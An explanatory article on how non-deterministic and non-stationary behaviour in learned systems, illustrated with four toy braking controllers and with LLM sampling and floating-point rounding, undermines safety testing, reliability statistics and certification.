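# Non-deterministic and non-stationary behaviour in learned systems: the problem for safety engineering and the responses

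## What do "non-deterministic" and "non-stationary" mean for a learned system?

A learned system, such as a language model or a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, is a program or machine whose behaviour comes from parameters that a training procedure fitted to data. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the resulting rules. *Safe AI* (2022) describes safety engineering, the discipline of showing that a machine is unlikely to hurt anyone, as moving from "deterministic, non-evolving systems" in well-defined surroundings to self-learning ones in largely unpredictable surroundings. The discipline's older methods assume that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates, a premise that Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues spelled out in *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016) for the Federal Aviation Administration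 (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a car closing on a stopped lorry without braking. A failure rate is how often a system fails to perform its intended function, per hour of operation or per use. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists probabilistic risk models and operational drift among the things that traditional safety cases already address. So the kind of randomness or change in a learned system matters more than the mere fact that it is present.

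### One braking controller, built four ways

Suppose a controller in a car reads the distance to the vehicle ahead several times a second and either brakes or does not. Controller A averages the last three readings and brakes when the average falls below 11 metres. Readings of 12, 10 and 8 metres average 10, so it brakes. With x(t) for the reading at step t and y(t) for the output, the whole design is

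y(t) = f(x(t), x(t−1), x(t−2))

or, for a window of k readings, y(t) = f(x(t), …, x(t−k+1)).

That line describes three properties, each of which can fail while the other two hold. The controller is deterministic because f is an ordinary function, so the same readings always give the same output. A bounded window of recent inputs is enough to determine the output, because the list of readings stops after the third. The controller is also stationary because f has no index t, so the rule is the same ten years after delivery as on the day of delivery.

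Controller B does the same averaging but at random fails to brake on 1% of the occasions when it should:

P(y(t) = brake | average below 11) = 0.99

It is non-deterministic. The last three readings still fix the probabilities, though, and the probabilities are the same every day.

Controller C corrects for a sensor that reads too long or too short. It stores a running estimate h of the sensor's bias and revises the estimate at every step:

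h(t+1) = g(h(t), x(t))

One simple choice of g is h(t+1) = 0.99 h(t) + 0.01 e(t), where e(t) is the latest gap between the main sensor and a second one (x(t) now holds both readings). The controller subtracts h from the average before comparing it with 11 metres. Two cars of the same model can then behave differently even if the last three distance readings average 11.2 metres in both. In one, months of driving have produced a bias estimate h of 0.5, so the corrected distance is 10.7 metres and the car brakes. In the other, h is zero and the car does not brake. Both controllers are deterministic, since the same readings and the same h always give the same output. But no fixed number of recent readings is enough to predict that output, because each old gap's contribution to h shrinks by 1% a step and never reaches zero. The stored h is a memory state, which is information that a system carries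 from one use to the next and that affects later outputs.

Controller D adjusts its threshold from feedback. The threshold drops by 5 centimetres each time the driver cancels a needless stop and rises by the same amount each time the driver has to brake first. After twelve cancelled stops, the threshold is 10.4 metres, so an average reading of 10.5 metres, which triggered the brakes in January, no longer does so in March. A system is stationary when the conditional distribution P(Y|X) is the same at every time t, where X is the last three readings and Y is the output. D is non-stationary because its threshold changes, and with it the output for the same readings. Engineers use the term online learning when a system's parameters change during operation in response to what it encounters.

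| Controller | Same input and state, same output? | Do three readings suffice? | Same rule on every date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: averages three readings | yes | yes | yes |
| B: misses 1% at random | no | yes, for the probabilities | yes |
| C: stores a bias estimate | yes | no | yes |
| D: re-tunes its threshold | yes | yes, given the day's threshold | no |

A stationary controller can become unsafe because road conditions are not stationary. A change of season may bring more fog and more short readings, which alters how often each X occurs but not what controller A does with it. Ice is worse because it makes eleven metres too short a distance to stop in, so the relation between distance and danger changes while A's rule stays the same. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) give a similar case from vehicle dynamics in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*.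 A car's yaw rate, the speed at which it turns about its vertical axis, follows different input-output relations near the limits of handling than in normal driving.

### What counts as state

Controllers C and D have more in common than the table suggests. Write θ for D's threshold and let x(t) include the driver's feedback. Then

θ(t+1) = g(θ(t), x(t))

which is C's equation with a different letter. Seen this way D never changes at all. It is a fixed rule with an unbounded memory, and the threshold is what it has stored. The same goes for a neural network that keeps training in service. If its weights (the network's learned parameters) count as part of the rule, the rule changes with every update. If they count as state, the update procedure g is the rule, and g stays the same. Ullrich and colleagues do the accounting the second way when they discuss temporal difference learning, a method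 in which a program keeps estimates of the long-run reward from each situation and revises them as it goes. They treat those estimates as the system's memory.

Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different work. An engineer who counts the threshold as part of the rule has a new system after every adjustment and must explain why tests of the old one still apply. An engineer who counts it as state has only one system to assess, but must show that every state it can reach is safe. This might be feasible for controller D. If the threshold is confined to between 9 and 13 metres and changes in steps of 5 centimetres, there are 81 values to check. Nobody can enumerate the reachable states of a network with millions of weights. The usual convention is to count parameters as part of the rule, so online learning counts as non-stationary. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety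 Assurance* distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI in the same way.

The relabelling does not remove every case of non-stationarity, either. Suppose the manufacturer sends an overnight update that sets the threshold to 10 metres. The car's past readings did not cause the change, so a memory of them cannot account for it. The rule stays the same only if the manufacturer's updates also count as inputs.

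Determinism turns on the same bookkeeping. Controller B's misses might come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a stored number into a random-looking sequence. Whoever includes that stored number in the state has a deterministic machine. (If the misses come from electrical noise in the sensor, there is no stored number to include.) Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the point out for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans, calls software tools and reacts to the results. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text, and a decoding procedure D draws from them. With S for the agent's state, the output Y is at first a random draw:

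Y ~ D(P(· | S))

Once the generator's state R is fixed as well, along with the weights, the context, the decoding procedure and the numerical environment, it becomes an ordinary function:

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

Deterministic execution describes one step under matched conditions. A deployed agent also consults web pages and databases that change between runs, so Hydari and Iqbal warn that it can behave differently even when its execution is deterministic.

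### Static, non-stationary and dynamic systems

Ullrich and colleagues propose a classification of learned systems that borrows from control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines through feedback. The classification is useful, but one of its labels can be confusing.

In their scheme, a static system has the same input-output relation at all times, so P(Y|X) at t+1 equals P(Y|X) at t. Their examples include common object detectors for automated driving. An engineer can analyse such a system by giving it inputs and observing the outputs.

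A dynamic system has a memory state that its inputs keep updating, and its input-output relation evolves with that memory:

h(t+1) = g(h(t), X(t))

P(Y|X) at t+1 = f(P(Y|X) at t, h(t))

Dynamic systems include recurrent neural networks, which pass an internal vector from each input to the next, and systems that learn online. A system that logs data is dynamic only if it uses the data to adapt while it runs. Controllers C and D are dynamic, whereas A and B are static if the three readings together count as the input. An engineer cannot analyse a dynamic system without considering its history of use, and Ullrich and colleagues add a stability criterion for this class only.

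What they call a non-stationary system has no memory state at all. Its input-output relation at time t depends only on the current input:

P(Y|X) at t = f(X(t))

Their leading example is the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which recalculates for each input sequence how much each part should influence every other part. The effective relation between a word and the model's response therefore changes with the surrounding text, but nothing carries over to the next use.

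A frozen transformer, one whose weights no longer change, is stationary in the ordinary sense because it assigns the same probabilities whenever it is given the same full context. The disagreement is over whether X stands for a single word, such as "bank", which the model treats differently depending on the preceding sentences, or for the whole passage, which always produces the same probabilities. By the tests applied to the braking controllers, a frozen transformer is a stationary system with a bounded window equal to the length of its context.

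The formal distinction between "static" and "non-stationary" in this scheme is also rather weak, since the output of any image classifier depends on its current input too. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on the idea that older systems have a "fixed mapping". The distinction is of some use in run-time monitoring. A monitor for a static system can treat a changed input-output relation as a sign of trouble, whereas a monitor for a transformer would have to allow for changes that are appropriate to the context.

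A product can also belong to a different class from the component inside it. The agent that Hydari and Iqbal describe keeps a state made up of the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of its environment, and updates that state after every action. This makes the agent dynamic, although the transformer inside it has no memory. The language model on its own is a borderline case. Ullrich and colleagues list autoregressive models, which take their own earlier outputs as inputs, among systems with memory, and a transformer works this way when it writes a paragraph token by token. It seems to be memoryless for a single prediction but dynamic over the whole paragraph.

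### "Non-deterministic" as a word for "hard to predict"

Official documents use these terms even more loosely. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* refers to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature" of AI algorithms and then assumes that the algorithm is "locked" before deployment. A locked algorithm does not evolve, but it may or may not be deterministic. The FAA roadmap equates learned AI with "fixed and deterministic algorithms", then a few pages later, still discussing learned AI, calls for tools suited to "the stochastic nature of AI". Wilkinson and colleagues contrast adaptive systems with deterministic ones as though no system could be both, but Controller D is both adaptive and deterministic.

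Confusing the two terms matters in practice because the remedies are different. Fixing the random seed makes controller B repeatable if its misses come from a random number generator, but it doesn't help with D. Freezing the threshold solves the problem in D, while B still misses one time in a hundred.

Some of the confusion comes from describing learning algorithms as "fundamentally stochastic", as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) do in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, although their white paper covers only systems that stop learning before they enter service. The description fits training better than it fits the trained model. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, illustrate the difference with a hypothetical credit-scoring system. Running the training code many times on different subsets of the data produces many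 models, which give the same applicant a range of scores, but any single model gives that applicant the same score every time. Cooper and colleagues also reserve "stochastic" for non-determinism that probability theory can handle. They argue that some non-determinism falls outside it, such as the choices that the machine-learning library PyTorch makes during training about how to run code fastest. Their claim that a trained model is deterministic needs one qualification, because Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, found that a fixed model with fixed input sometimes gives varying results even on one platform.

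A deterministic system can still be unpredictable to an observer. Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues (2007), in *Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)*, describe an unmanned aircraft that turns right when an obstacle lies at zero degrees or more from its heading, and left otherwise. It turns right for an obstacle at +0.01° and left for one at −0.01°, but the two encounters look identical to an observer who can judge angles only to within a degree. Neidhoefer and colleagues call such a system ideally deterministic but functionally non-deterministic, meaning that its outputs do not repeat within the limits of what the observer can measure.

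Neidhoefer and colleagues also simulated five vehicles converging on a common point, using a guidance method that steers by computed fields of attraction and repulsion. Four runs with slightly different starting positions ended in drastically different manoeuvres. A second guidance method gave repeatable paths despite considerable noise in the starting positions, and oncoming vehicles passed on the right, as aviation rules require. The simulations show that a system can be repeatable in the laboratory but unpredictable in traffic, though a handful of runs cannot show how common the problem is. The researchers also acknowledge that what counts as a "small" change in conditions or a "large" change in behaviour is a matter of judgement.

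Controller A has a mild form of the same defect, since averages of 10.99 and 11.01 metres look alike to a driver but produce opposite actions. Nobody can predict a particular miss by Controller B, but if the misses are independent, there will be about 10,000 in a million occasions for braking, usually within 200 either way. A failure rate describes totals like this, so a safety engineer may find B's randomness easier to argue about than a deterministic rule whose output flips on differences too small to measure.

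## Which steps of safety reasoning depend on fixed and repeatable behaviour?

*Safe AI* names four premises of traditional safety engineering: a responsible human can take over when the machine fails, the machine behaves deterministically so engineers can test it, its operating conditions are well defined, and its specification is complete and correct before it enters service. In the paper's running example, an automatic emergency brake for a car, no human can take over because the brake has to react faster than people can. Engineers turn to learned perception for such a system because they cannot list every traffic situation in advance, and that inability undermines the premises about operating conditions and specification.

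*Safe AI* treats non-determinism as a loss of testability and cites a NASA study of software that controlled a vehicle's acceleration. The study found possible race conditions, in which the result depends on which of several parallel processes reads a sensor first, and called the software "untestable". That finding did not involve machine learning, so the problem is an old one. "Untestable" would be too strong a word for controller B, because its random misses add up to a predictable rate, although a single run cannot show how reliably B handles a given case.

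The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual process. Engineers first identify hazards and rate their risks, then specify and build safeguards, verify the result, and maintain and monitor the system while documenting every change. The table relates five parts of this process to the three properties of controller A.

| | Same input and state, same output | A few recent inputs suffice | Same rule on every date |
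|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and failure analysis | not essential if analysts know the probabilities | essential, unless analysts can list the stored states | essential |
| Verification by test | essential for settling an input in one run, but not for estimating a failure rate | essential, unless testers reset the state | essential |
| Regression testing | essential for comparing outputs one by one | essential, unless testers reset the state | essential between releases |
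| Reproducing an incident | essential | essential, unless a log holds the state | essential, unless someone kept the old version |
| Configuration control | not essential | essential, unless the record includes the state | essential |

### Hazard and failure analysis

In a failure analysis, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects through the system. For Controller B, they can easily record that it fails to brake on 1% of the occasions when it should. A driver who needs the automatic brake 50 times a year can then expect one failure every two years.

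Controller C, which stores an estimate of its main sensor's bias, is harder to analyse. If the second sensor, which C uses for comparison, starts to read two metres too long, C's estimate gradually shifts until it treats the main sensor as reading two metres short. C then adds two metres to every distance and brakes at nine metres instead of eleven. Replacing the second sensor does not correct the error at once, because the stored error takes 69 steps to halve. An analyst who inspects the car just after the repair will find two good sensors and a brake that still acts late. The failure model in Butler and Finelli (1993), *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, allows for this kind of case, since it includes design flaws that corrupt the internal state and make later outputs wrong, as well as flaws that produce a wrong output directly.

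Controller D's list of failures goes out of date as the threshold moves. For example, "does not brake at 10.5 metres" belongs on the list in March but not in January.

A risk assessment can also become wrong while the model stays frozen. The National Academies point out that training tends to favour accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones, so the error rate rises if the rare cases become common. They give the example of a medical imaging system that engineers train on data from a university hospital and then install in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. The likelihoods in the risk assessment are then wrong, even if its list of possible failures is still right.

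### Verification by test

Engineers can verify conventional software in some ways other than testing, such as proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. These methods are of limited help with large neural networks, because nobody knows how to state formally that an image contains a car, and the methods that can prove a network robust to small disturbances do not scale to large networks. The National Academies conclude that verification "is forced to rely on testing".

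Controller A always gives the same result when a test is repeated, but a single pass from a non-deterministic system is much weaker evidence. If a fault appears in 1 of 100 runs of the same input, the system will pass ten repeats with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. A tester who wants a 99% chance of seeing the fault at least once needs 459 repeats for that input alone, and the number of possible inputs is enormous.

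So engineers usually ask about the whole stream of inputs instead. Let p be the probability that the system fails on a demand, meaning an occasion on which it has to act. If p is the same every time and the demands are independent, the system gets through n of them without failure with probability

(1 − p)^n

Butler and Finelli start from the same expression. Now take p to be the worst failure probability that anyone is willing to accept. A system exactly that bad passes the whole test with probability (1 − p)^n, and a worse one passes less often. To have confidence C that the system is no worse than p, the tester makes this probability equal to 1 − C:

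(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands and 99% confidence, n is about 46,050, and the system must handle all of those demands without failure. This is a realistic amount of testing. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 demands for the same limit. Assessors applied this limit to a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain.

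*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "99% confidence" means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 1% chance of passing, not that there is a 99% probability that the system meets the limit.

The derivation does not assume that the software is deterministic. Even deterministic software has a failure probability in this sense, because its inputs arrive in a random sequence and it handles some of them incorrectly. Controller B adds a second source of randomness, inside the controller itself. The failure probability p includes both sources, so the number of demands is the same.

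### The limits of testing for very high reliability

For a system that runs continuously, the corresponding formula is T = −ln(1 − C)/λ, where C is the confidence level, λ the failure rate per hour and T the number of failure-free hours required. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes about 4.6 billion failure-free hours. One machine would need about 525,000 years to accumulate them, and a thousand machines running day and night would need 525 years.

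The limit of one in a billion comes from civil aviation and is less strict than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this limit would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by calculating how long a tester should expect to wait for a single failure. If a system fails with probability one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, the average wait is 10 billion hours, which is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The wait would be only 1.32 years for a system that receives one input a day if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. Flight controls, however, take ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at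 that speed would save no time.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, in which the assessor begins with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. For an assessor who begins with no relevant knowledge and sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing that many failure-free hours first. This is a different statistical question from the one about 99% confidence, but the answer is of the same order of magnitude.

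Finding and repairing faults during the test does not solve the problem. In one dataset that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testing first reveals the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

Knowledge from outside the test can reduce the testing needed, but only to a limited extent. Zhao and colleagues consider the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States, who caused 1.09 per hundred million miles in 2013. Classical statistics requires 275 million fatality-free miles for 95% confidence. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, but one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.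 The assessor needs a basis for the 90%, such as a simple safety subsystem without learned parts that engineers can verify by conventional means. When the required reliability is extreme, the conclusion depends almost entirely on prior belief. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, the target is a median of a million hours to failure and the test lasts a thousand hours, so the assessor essentially has to believe in the million hours beforehand.

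Engineers have known this for decades. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way. Learned systems worsen the problem because they make engineers rely more on testing and also weaken the assumptions behind the formula.

### Assumptions behind the formula

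The derivation used one value of p for every demand. This requires the system to stay the same throughout the test and the later use to which the result applies. The operational profile, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs occur in real use, must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program has a reliability only in relation to a particular environment, and remark that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Butler and Finelli point out that if p changes with time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, after putting the system into a state typical of that moment. They regard this as hopeless for very reliable systems, because testing is already infeasible when p is constant.

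The tests must also resemble real use, and for learned systems nobody can fully check this in advance. For example, a self-driving car needs to detect when it meets a kind of object that was absent from its training data. Engineers can test this ability on unfamiliar objects they have set aside, but the measured error rate is valid only if those objects are typical of the unfamiliar ones the car will meet on the road. The National Academies note that this assumption is impossible to test before deployment.

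Finally, multiplying (1 − p) by itself n times is valid only if the demands are independent. This is perhaps the easiest assumption to overlook, because a long run of successes looks the same whether or not it holds.

### Correlated tests

Test results are positively correlated when one result makes the same result more likely in another test. A sudden change in driving conditions, for example, can cause a self-driving car to make a series of mistakes. Memory can have the same effect, as when controller C acquires a wrong bias estimate and misjudges one stop after another. Independence is most plausible for a system that acts rarely and returns to the same starting state between actions.

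Salako and Zhao use a model with two parameters. One is x, the probability that any given demand fails, and the other is λ, the probability that the next demand fails too after a failure. The probability of passing n demands in a row is

(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n−1)

When λ equals x, a failure does not affect the outcome of the next demand, and the expression reduces to (1 − x)^n. If failures come in bursts of ten on average, λ is 0.9. A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands will then pass 46,050 tests about 63% of the time, compared with 1% under independence. The overall failure rate is the same, but bursts are a tenth as frequent as independent failures, so a test is more likely to miss them all. If λ is 1, the first outcome repeats forever, so the system passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999 and the tests provide almost no evidence about its failure rate.

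An assessor rarely knows λ. Salako and Zhao therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, which takes a few beliefs that the assessor can defend and finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. They gave their assessor a 5% prior belief each in positive correlation and in negative correlation, where failures and successes tend to alternate. As failure-free tests accumulated, confidence that the failure probability was below 1 in 10,000 rose to a peak and then fell towards zero.

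A simplified version of the calculation shows how successful tests can, surprisingly, end up reducing confidence. Suppose there are only three possibilities. With probability 75%, the system is good and fails on 1 in 100,000 demands. With probability 20%, it is bad and fails on 1 in 10,000, and the tests are independent. With probability 5%, it has the same failure rate as the bad system, but the tests are perfectly correlated.

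| Demands passed without failure | Confidence that the system is good, if the tests are certainly independent | The same, with 5% on "bad and perfectly correlated" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 76% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.07% |

Early passes quickly rule out a bad system with independent test results, leaving either a good system or a bad one with perfectly correlated results. A good system that fails on 1 in 100,000 demands should fail about ten times in a million, so a perfect record of that length begins to count against this explanation. It doesn't count against the bad system with perfectly correlated results, because once that system passes one test, it passes all the others.

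A very small doubt about whether test runs are independent can greatly weaken the reliability claim they support. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers 100,000 failure-free runs of a system that certainly has some faults. If the runs are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor instead gives positive correlation between runs a prior probability of 0.35%, the reported limit at the same confidence is 1 in 10, about 2,100 times worse. The paper's formula seems to give about 1 in 4 for these inputs, so the exact figure is doubtful, but either limit would be too high to be useful. Negative correlation made almost no difference when no failures occurred.

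These results are worst cases because the method assigns all of the doubt to perfect correlation. In practice, perfect correlation would mean something like a test generator that never produces a difficult input, or a checking program that misses failures. More tests of the same kind cannot rule this out, but inspecting the generator and the checker might. So the results seem to support auditing the test set-up more than abandoning testing.

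Confidence does not collapse in two cases. The first is when the system might be entirely free of faults, as a simple nuclear protection system might. Confidence then levels off as the perfect record grows, at about 93% given a 70% prior belief in a faultless system and a 5% belief in positive correlation. Salako and Zhao do not expect faultless software in self-driving cars. The second case is when the system fails a few times. Perfectly correlated tests would either all fail or all pass, so a mixed record rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then climb towards certainty, although each failure greatly increases the testing needed.

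### Regression testing

After changing a system, engineers rerun the old tests to see whether anything has got worse. With controller A, a single changed output shows that the change affected the system's behaviour. With controller B, they have to compare failure counts. Suppose the old version missed 10 times in 1,000 braking tests and the new one misses 20 times. Although the failure rate doubled, the difference is less than two standard deviations, so it could be due to chance.

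With C, a test that passes when run first may fail when run after a hundred others, because the bias estimate has moved. Testers have to reset the estimate before each test. With D, running tests that include driver feedback also alters the threshold. D also changes without anyone releasing a new version, so there is no obvious time to rerun the tests.

Regression testing is not straightforward even for conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. The only remedy they see is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

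### Reproducing an incident

Suppose a car hits a stopped lorry, and its log shows that the last three distance readings averaged 10.5 metres and that the controller sent no command to brake. If the car had controller A, investigators can replay the readings through A and see that it commands braking. Because A has only one possible response to those readings, they can conclude that either the hardware did not execute the program correctly or the log is wrong.

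Controller B will also brake in 99 replays out of 100, so a replay in which it brakes could lead investigators to look for a hardware fault that does not exist. To reproduce the miss, they would need the random numbers that B drew at the time. For C, they would need the bias estimate at the moment of the crash, and for D, the threshold. D's threshold was 10.4 metres in March, which explains the whole accident, but it may have changed again before anyone examines the car. The three readings are a complete record only for A, so the manufacturer has to decide before an accident what else to log for the other controllers.

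### Configuration control

Configuration control means recording which version of each part the assessors approved and preventing unapproved changes. Random output does not interfere with configuration control, since every copy of B has the same 1% miss rate. But a thousand cars with controller D may leave the factory identical and have dozens of different thresholds a year later, all under the same part number. C has the same problem if the record leaves out the stored bias estimate.

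Some learned systems also need to change. The National Academies argue that a system in an open environment, where new kinds of vehicle or disease keep appearing, needs an "outer loop" in which engineers detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the system. Each retraining produces a configuration that nobody has assessed, and engineers cannot assume that earlier evidence still applies to it. If they freeze the system to keep the evidence valid, the system will be unable to deal with the novelties.

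### Is randomness anything new?

Hardware has always failed at random. Safety engineers handle this by using statistics on component lifetimes to work out failure rates, and by duplicating unreliable parts to build a reliable system. It is therefore not obvious why a random learned system should need a new kind of reasoning.

Controller B's miss rate can go into a risk calculation alongside the brake pump's failure rate. Duplicating the controller also reduces the risk. If two B controllers miss independently, both miss on only 1 in 10,000 occasions.

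That last calculation assumes that the two controllers miss independently. If the same patch of fog causes both to miss, the second adds little protection. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for breakdowns of electrically isolated processors, but not for design errors. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others for any program. Two neural networks trained on the same data would presumably share even more of their mistakes.

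The other condition is stability. A failure rate from last year predicts next year's failures only if the process that produces them stays the same. The rate itself may change, provided that the law by which it changes is known and fixed. Hardware parts, for example, fail more often as they age, but wear usually follows a known pattern. Butler and Finelli note that if lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution, a standard statistical model of ageing, and its shape is known, engineers can convert the data into the constant-rate form and proceed as before.

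Controller D has no such law, because its threshold depends on each driver's habits, and the people who will drive next year's cars have not yet formed those habits. Salako and Zhao accept a similar limit on their own results. They write that the probability of failure per demand is a meaningful measure only while the failure process is stationary, and that for other systems assessors should estimate the probability of failure-free operation over a future period.

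A test result can be badly misleading if the system's failure probability changes afterwards. A system that fails on 1 in 100,000 demands will more likely than not pass a test of 46,050 demands, and that pass would be justified. If a software update or a harsh winter then raises its failure probability to 1 in 1,000, the next 46,050 demands will produce about 46 failures on average.

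## Why can the same input give different outputs, and can this be stopped?

In theory, a frozen language model computes the same probabilities every time it receives the same text. Two people who send it the same question can still get different answers, for two unrelated reasons. The software that runs the model usually deliberately picks tokens at random from those probabilities. The results of the model's arithmetic can also differ slightly between runs, so answers sometimes vary even when random sampling is turned off.

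### Deliberate randomness

A language model gives every possible next token a score. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-support agent is about to take one of four actions in a refund dispute. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. (The example treats each action as a single token, which real systems would split into several.) A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

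p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favour high scores.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The program then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.637, escalates if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, and so on. The agent therefore escalates about one in five identical complaints. An unlikely draw often changes only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change what an agent does next. For example, an agent might query a database for "active" customers in one run and "active or pending" customers in another.

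This is the same kind of randomness as controller B's, and reusing a recorded seed makes a run repeatable in the same way. Greedy decoding, which is what a "temperature zero" setting normally means, removes the randomness by always taking the token with the highest score. Both methods rely on the scores being identical from one run to the next.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers round most numbers to a fixed number of binary digits. Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), often in a 16-bit format called BF16 that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The next number after 1 in BF16 is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add the numbers a = 0.0016, b = 0.0027 and c = 1 in different orders:

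(a + b) + c = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds to 1.0078125

a + (b + c) = 0.0016 + 1, which rounds to 1

Adding the two small numbers together first brings the total just past halfway between 1 and the next BF16 number, so it rounds up. The total stays at 1 if they are added one at a time, because each is too small to change it. The 32-bit format FP32 has 16 more binary digits and gives the same result in both orders.

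A language model computes each score by adding up long lists of such numbers in layer after layer. The discrepancies rarely matter, because the leading token is usually well ahead. Yuan and colleagues show a case where it was not. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the two scores, which is exactly the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. So a single rounding step in one score seems to explain the whole change.

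Greedy decoding picks "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. The model uses the chosen word to compute the next one, so the two answers can increasingly diverge. Recording the seed does not prevent this. In the refund example, a draw of 0.638 means "escalate", but if rounding had raised the first probability from 0.637 to 0.639, the same draw would mean "look up order".

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, explain why only close contests are at risk. With two candidate tokens, softmax reduces to

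p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

and a small change δ in the gap between the scores changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.125, a probability of 50% moves by 3.1 percentage points, but a probability of 99% moves by only 0.12.

Their measurements fit this account. They gave ten exam questions to four models on four kinds of processor, 50 times in each configuration, while the processor also handled 1 to 15 other questions. The raw scores fluctuated by similar amounts whatever the probability, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they lay between about 0.1 and 0.9. About 90% of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The pattern was much the same for every model and processor, and for versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues infer that some models are less repeatable than others because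 their answers contain more near-ties between candidate tokens or are longer. Length alone can have a large effect. If one token in a thousand flips, a 100-token answer has a 90% chance of coming out unchanged, while a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance.

### Why other people's requests matter

Rounding alone does not explain the variation, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same result every time, so something must change the order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 on the AI laboratory Thinking Machines' research blog, *Connectionism*, Horace He and colleagues disputed the common explanation that a GPU performs thousands of calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order. They point out that multiplying the same matrices twice on a GPU normally gives results that match to the last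 bit.

What does change is the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software divides long sums into blocks. Suppose the numbers are 1, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.003. On a busy server, one processor core might add all four from left to right in BF16, and the total stays at 1 because each addition is too small to register. On a quiet server, the software might give two numbers each to two cores. The second core gets 0.006, which is large enough to raise the total to 1.0078125. (GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so real discrepancies are smaller.)

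The answer a user gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Willison, who blogs about software, quotes the post's remark that servers without GPUs have the same problem. Whether the server is deterministic again depends on what counts as its input. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS* that if the whole batch is the input, the server may be deterministic even though each user sees varying answers.

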